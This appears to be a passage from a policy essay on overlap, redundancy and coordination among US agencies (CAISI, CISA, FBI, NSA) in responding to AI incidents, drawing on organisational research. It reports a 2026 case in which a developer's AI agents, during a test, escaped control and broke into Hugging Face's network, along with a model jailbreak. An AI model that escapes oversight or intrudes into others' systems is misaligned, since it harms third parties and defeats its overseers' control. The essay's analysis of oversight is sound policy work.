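In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the idea that duplication in government is waste. He began with a flight on which the rudder failed, but the pilot landed safely because other parts of the aircraft could compensate. Landau thought government could use the same principle. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his central claim, which he took from the mathematician John von Neumann: adding spare parts one at a time makes a system many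 times more reliable.

If each agency overlooks one warning in ten, two agencies working independently will both overlook only one in 100, and three only one in 1,000. A second agency can also expose errors that the first would never notice in its own work. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected".

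The July 2026 break-in fits this argument. Hugging Face's staff, not OpenAI's monitors, stopped the agents' attack, using evidence from their own network. METR's review then corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' goals.

The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell applied the case for overlap to spy agencies in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006). Freeman and Rossi quote her warning that unifying agencies can destroy "needed safeguards" and end useful competition. In 2002, overlap between American intelligence agencies produced a correct answer, but senior officials did not act on it. Most of the agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were unsuitable for that, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The tubes were in fact for rockets, but the government's joint estimate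 adopted the majority view and recorded the other as a dissent.

Overlap between agencies is not usually designed as a safeguard. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), attributes much of it to congressional committees, which create and protect programmes to defend their own territory. Federal agencies ran 82 programmes to improve teacher quality, for example. Overlap in AI policy may also come more from rivalry between departments than from a wish to have one agency check another's work.

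### When backups fail together

A backup, such as a duplicate reporting route, can fail for the same reason as the original. For example, the joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had two rubber seals, and cold weather had stiffened both. Acquisition Talk mistakenly presents the seal as a part with no backup.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described three ways in which adding protection can reduce safety in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guards at nuclear plants:

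- **A shared or new cause of failure.** Each extra guard is another person who might help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 were willing to do so, a force of 50 would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 100 about a 10% chance.
- **Shirking.** Guards may be less alert if they expect someone else to notice an intruder.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

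In *How a System Backfires*, Navid Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation shows that adding guards could backfire in these ways, but not how often it does. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn suggested other ways, such as making existing guards feel less valued, and cited interviews suggesting that such effects had appeared at some American plants after 2001. But he pointed out that these arguments show only that planners should think carefully about the number of guards. More guards might still make a plant much safer.

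Overlap between organizations that handle AI incidents could cause three problems. If CAISI, the NSA and METR each test a model but all rely on the developer's description of what happened, they may repeat the same error. An FBI agent who sees a strange report may assume that CISA is handling it. A developer might run a riskier test because it expects government testers to catch any problem later. To make overlap useful, agencies would need separate sources of evidence, and somebody would have to check that at least one agency had followed up each report.

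### Connecting agencies without merging them

Freeman and Rossi object to lumping all shared authority together as "redundancy", because different arrangements cause different problems. Their four types all have equivalents in AI policy:

| Arrangement | AI example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Two agencies do the same job | CAISI and the NSA both test models | Wasted effort, conflicting results |
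| Agencies do related jobs in different fields | The Treasury works with banks, CISA with utilities | Inconsistent advice |
| Agencies with different missions meet on one case | The FBI wants evidence from a server that CISA wants to help rebuild | Each gets in the other's way |
| Several agencies must agree | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the classified tests together | One can hold up the others |

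Congress or the president can connect agencies by letting one consult another, requiring it to do so, or requiring it to respond publicly to the other's advice. A stronger version makes the agency follow the advice unless it can justify doing otherwise, and the strongest gives the other agency a veto. Agencies can also sign agreements with each other or write rules jointly.

A duty to consult and reply might have suited Commerce's June order against Fable 5 better than a veto, which could have blocked urgent action. Commerce could still have issued the order that Friday evening, but it would have had to respond in writing to government testers' findings on the jailbreak within, say, three days.

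Written agreements between agencies do not guarantee effective coordination. About 15 federal agencies deal with food safety, and they had 71 agreements with each other by 2010. GAO had found in 2008 that their oversight was inconsistent and their coordination ineffective. Informal contact sometimes lasts longer. Freeman and Rossi describe career officials from several departments who had met regularly over lunch for 25 years to compare how they handled similar problems.

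The Center for Progressive Reform's *How to improve allocations of regulatory authority* separates three choices that policymakers often confuse: whether to centralise authority, whether to let it overlap, and whether to make agencies coordinate or let them act alone. The best choice can differ by task. Incident reports could go to one central desk, so callers need only one number. Two agencies could test the same model, because the second might find what the first missed. An engineer who sees an AI agent escaping should be able to cut its connection without consulting anyone.

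### When a central office gets biased reports

Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) describes research which found that more coordination doesn't always require more central control. Supporters of a central body often assume that it does. The article quotes a legislator, Jim Ramstad, who argued after the 2001 attacks that the intelligence agencies needed a director because they needed better coordination.

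Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), model a company with two divisions. Each division must make a decision, *d*, that suits its local conditions, *θ*, but also fits the other division's decision. The first division's profit is a constant *K* minus two losses:

π₁ = K − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The first loss comes from ignoring local conditions, and the second from failing to match the other division's decision. The number δ measures how much matching matters. Only a division's own manager knows its conditions, and each manager cares more about their own division's profit than the other's. The managers can either report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or talk to each other and decide for themselves, but in both cases nobody can check what anyone says.

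Suppose the best local decision is 10 for one division and 0 for the other, and matching matters so much that headquarters will set both at roughly the average, 5. The first manager could raise the average to 7 by reporting 14 instead of 10. Headquarters expects this and discounts the report, so it learns less. As matching becomes more important, the managers' reports to headquarters become less informative, but their messages to each other become more informative because both managers want to avoid a mismatch. Alonso and colleagues therefore conclude that if the managers' interests are close enough, they can coordinate better by deciding separately than headquarters can, however important coordination is.

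But headquarters does better when managers are strongly biased and coordination matters a great deal. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek also found that managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, so headquarters can be better informed than either manager.

AI incidents often need close coordination. For example, one company should not wipe a server while another is using it to trace the AI agents. Some participants are more biased than others. The FBI and CISA could probably settle most questions between themselves, because both want the intruder out, even if the FBI would sometimes like to watch it for longer. A developer facing lawsuits has a much stronger reason to play an incident down, and this is a reason for having a central body that can decide for everyone.

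However, headquarters in the model can rely only on what managers tell it, while investigators of a real incident can check a developer's account against its logs. Getting the logs may therefore matter more than whether the investigators work in a central office or in several agencies.

### Staff, money and expertise

CAISI had about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year in August 2026, Gold reported. Its British counterpart had three times the staff and a much larger budget. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. A desk with two people on duty would take about a third of CAISI's staff, leaving about 20 people for all other work, including testing models.

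CAISI also had no permanent director, and Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had already lost a third of its staff when the White House proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The center's analysts also doubt that the Treasury has the expertise to lead on AI risks outside banking.

Developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, but government testers can do some things that developers can't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can properly test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

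Hiring more staff would be fairly cheap. CAISI would need about 60 more people to match the British institute, which would add roughly $30 million a year at its present cost per head. Creating the Department of Homeland Security was expected to cost about 20 times as much each year, before adjusting for inflation. New staff would also make coordination easier, since an agency with 30 people can hardly spare any to work at another agency.

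Expert staff don't help if nobody consults them. Government testers already knew Fable's safeguards, but as far as the main public accounts show, nobody asked them about the jailbreak before Commerce acted. Staff also can't replace legal powers. Britain's institute is better funded than CAISI, but it can't make a developer hand over its logs.

### Which failures in 2026 better coordination would have prevented

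The six cases below come from earlier in this account, and the judgements in the second column are necessarily rough:

| What went wrong in 2026 | Would better coordination between agencies have helped? | What else was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI let its test continue after the June alert | No, since apparently no agency knew | A reporting duty, or an automatic stop |
| Nobody connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack for a week | Possibly, if the FBI had shared the technical details with agencies that knew the developers | A direct channel between companies |
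| Commerce restricted two models on disputed evidence | Probably, since government testers could have checked it | An agreed scale for jailbreaks |
| CAISI staff could not attend interagency meetings | Only if the White House had wanted them there | A secure legal mandate |
| Most users of encryption heard of its weaknesses months late | Slightly: agencies could have agreed on one public message | A decision on how much to reveal, and when |
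| Criminals used AI to break into poorly protected systems | Somewhat, through faster warnings | Basic security, and staff to help victims |

The Commerce case is the only one in which better coordination between agencies seems likely to have changed the outcome much. In July, it might have helped agencies identify the attacker sooner, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. This supports the view that agencies need powers, information and staff at least as much as better links with each other.

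Six cases are a small sample, though, and agencies were lucky in July that Hugging Face stopped the agents. Otherwise, a week's delay in finding the agents' owner could have been very harmful. Coordination may also matter more as agencies gain staff and receive more reports, because they will have more information to share.

### Why inquiries so often blame poor coordination

Much of the evidence on coordination comes from official inquiries, which governments usually set up after something has gone badly wrong. In *Explaining Success and Failure in Crisis Coordination*, Boin and Bynander (2015) observe that almost every review of a major crisis identifies coordination as a critical failure and recommends more of it. The proposed solutions rarely work. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging coordination fairly. Boin and Bynander therefore try to explain successes as well as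 failures.

Studying only failures can make a common problem look like a cause. Suppose agencies communicate badly in 80% of emergencies, whether or not the response succeeds. Investigators who studied ten failed responses would find bad communication in about eight, and might reasonably blame it. They would have to study successful responses too to see that bad communication was just as common in those.

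Some successful responses also had serious coordination problems. On 11 September 2001, fire crews at the Pentagon worked despite overloaded radios and an uncooperative neighbouring department, and air traffic controllers landed every aircraft while the government's conference calls were failing. If those responses had gone badly, an inquiry could easily have blamed these problems.

Hindsight makes this worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those people thought that outcome had been more likely than the others did, and gave more weight to the facts that pointed to it. An investigator who knows that an agent later broke into Hugging Face will likewise find OpenAI's June alert more alarming than it looked to an engineer with many other alerts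 to read.

Investigators may also expect more order than is possible in an emergency. *Introducing a fragmentation perspective on coordination in crisis management*, based on fieldwork with emergency commanders, argues that dealing with ambiguity and interruptions is a normal part of coordinating. Groenendaal, Helsloot and Scholtens (2013), in *A Critical Examination of the Assumptions Regarding Centralized Coordination*, question the usual assumptions about central control in large emergencies. By this reasoning, confusion in the first hour is weak evidence that a response was badly organised.

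Inquiries can use tapes and logs, as the 9/11 Commission did, to establish that information did not arrive. These records are much weaker evidence that a different agency structure would have delivered the information or changed the outcome.

AI incidents could provide better evidence. A reviewer could examine every loss of control that OpenAI disclosed to California's investigators, including those that ended harmlessly, and record who noticed the problem, whom they told and how long it took to stop the agents. If the harmless cases involved the same delays as the Hugging Face break-in, faster communication would probably not explain why they ended well.
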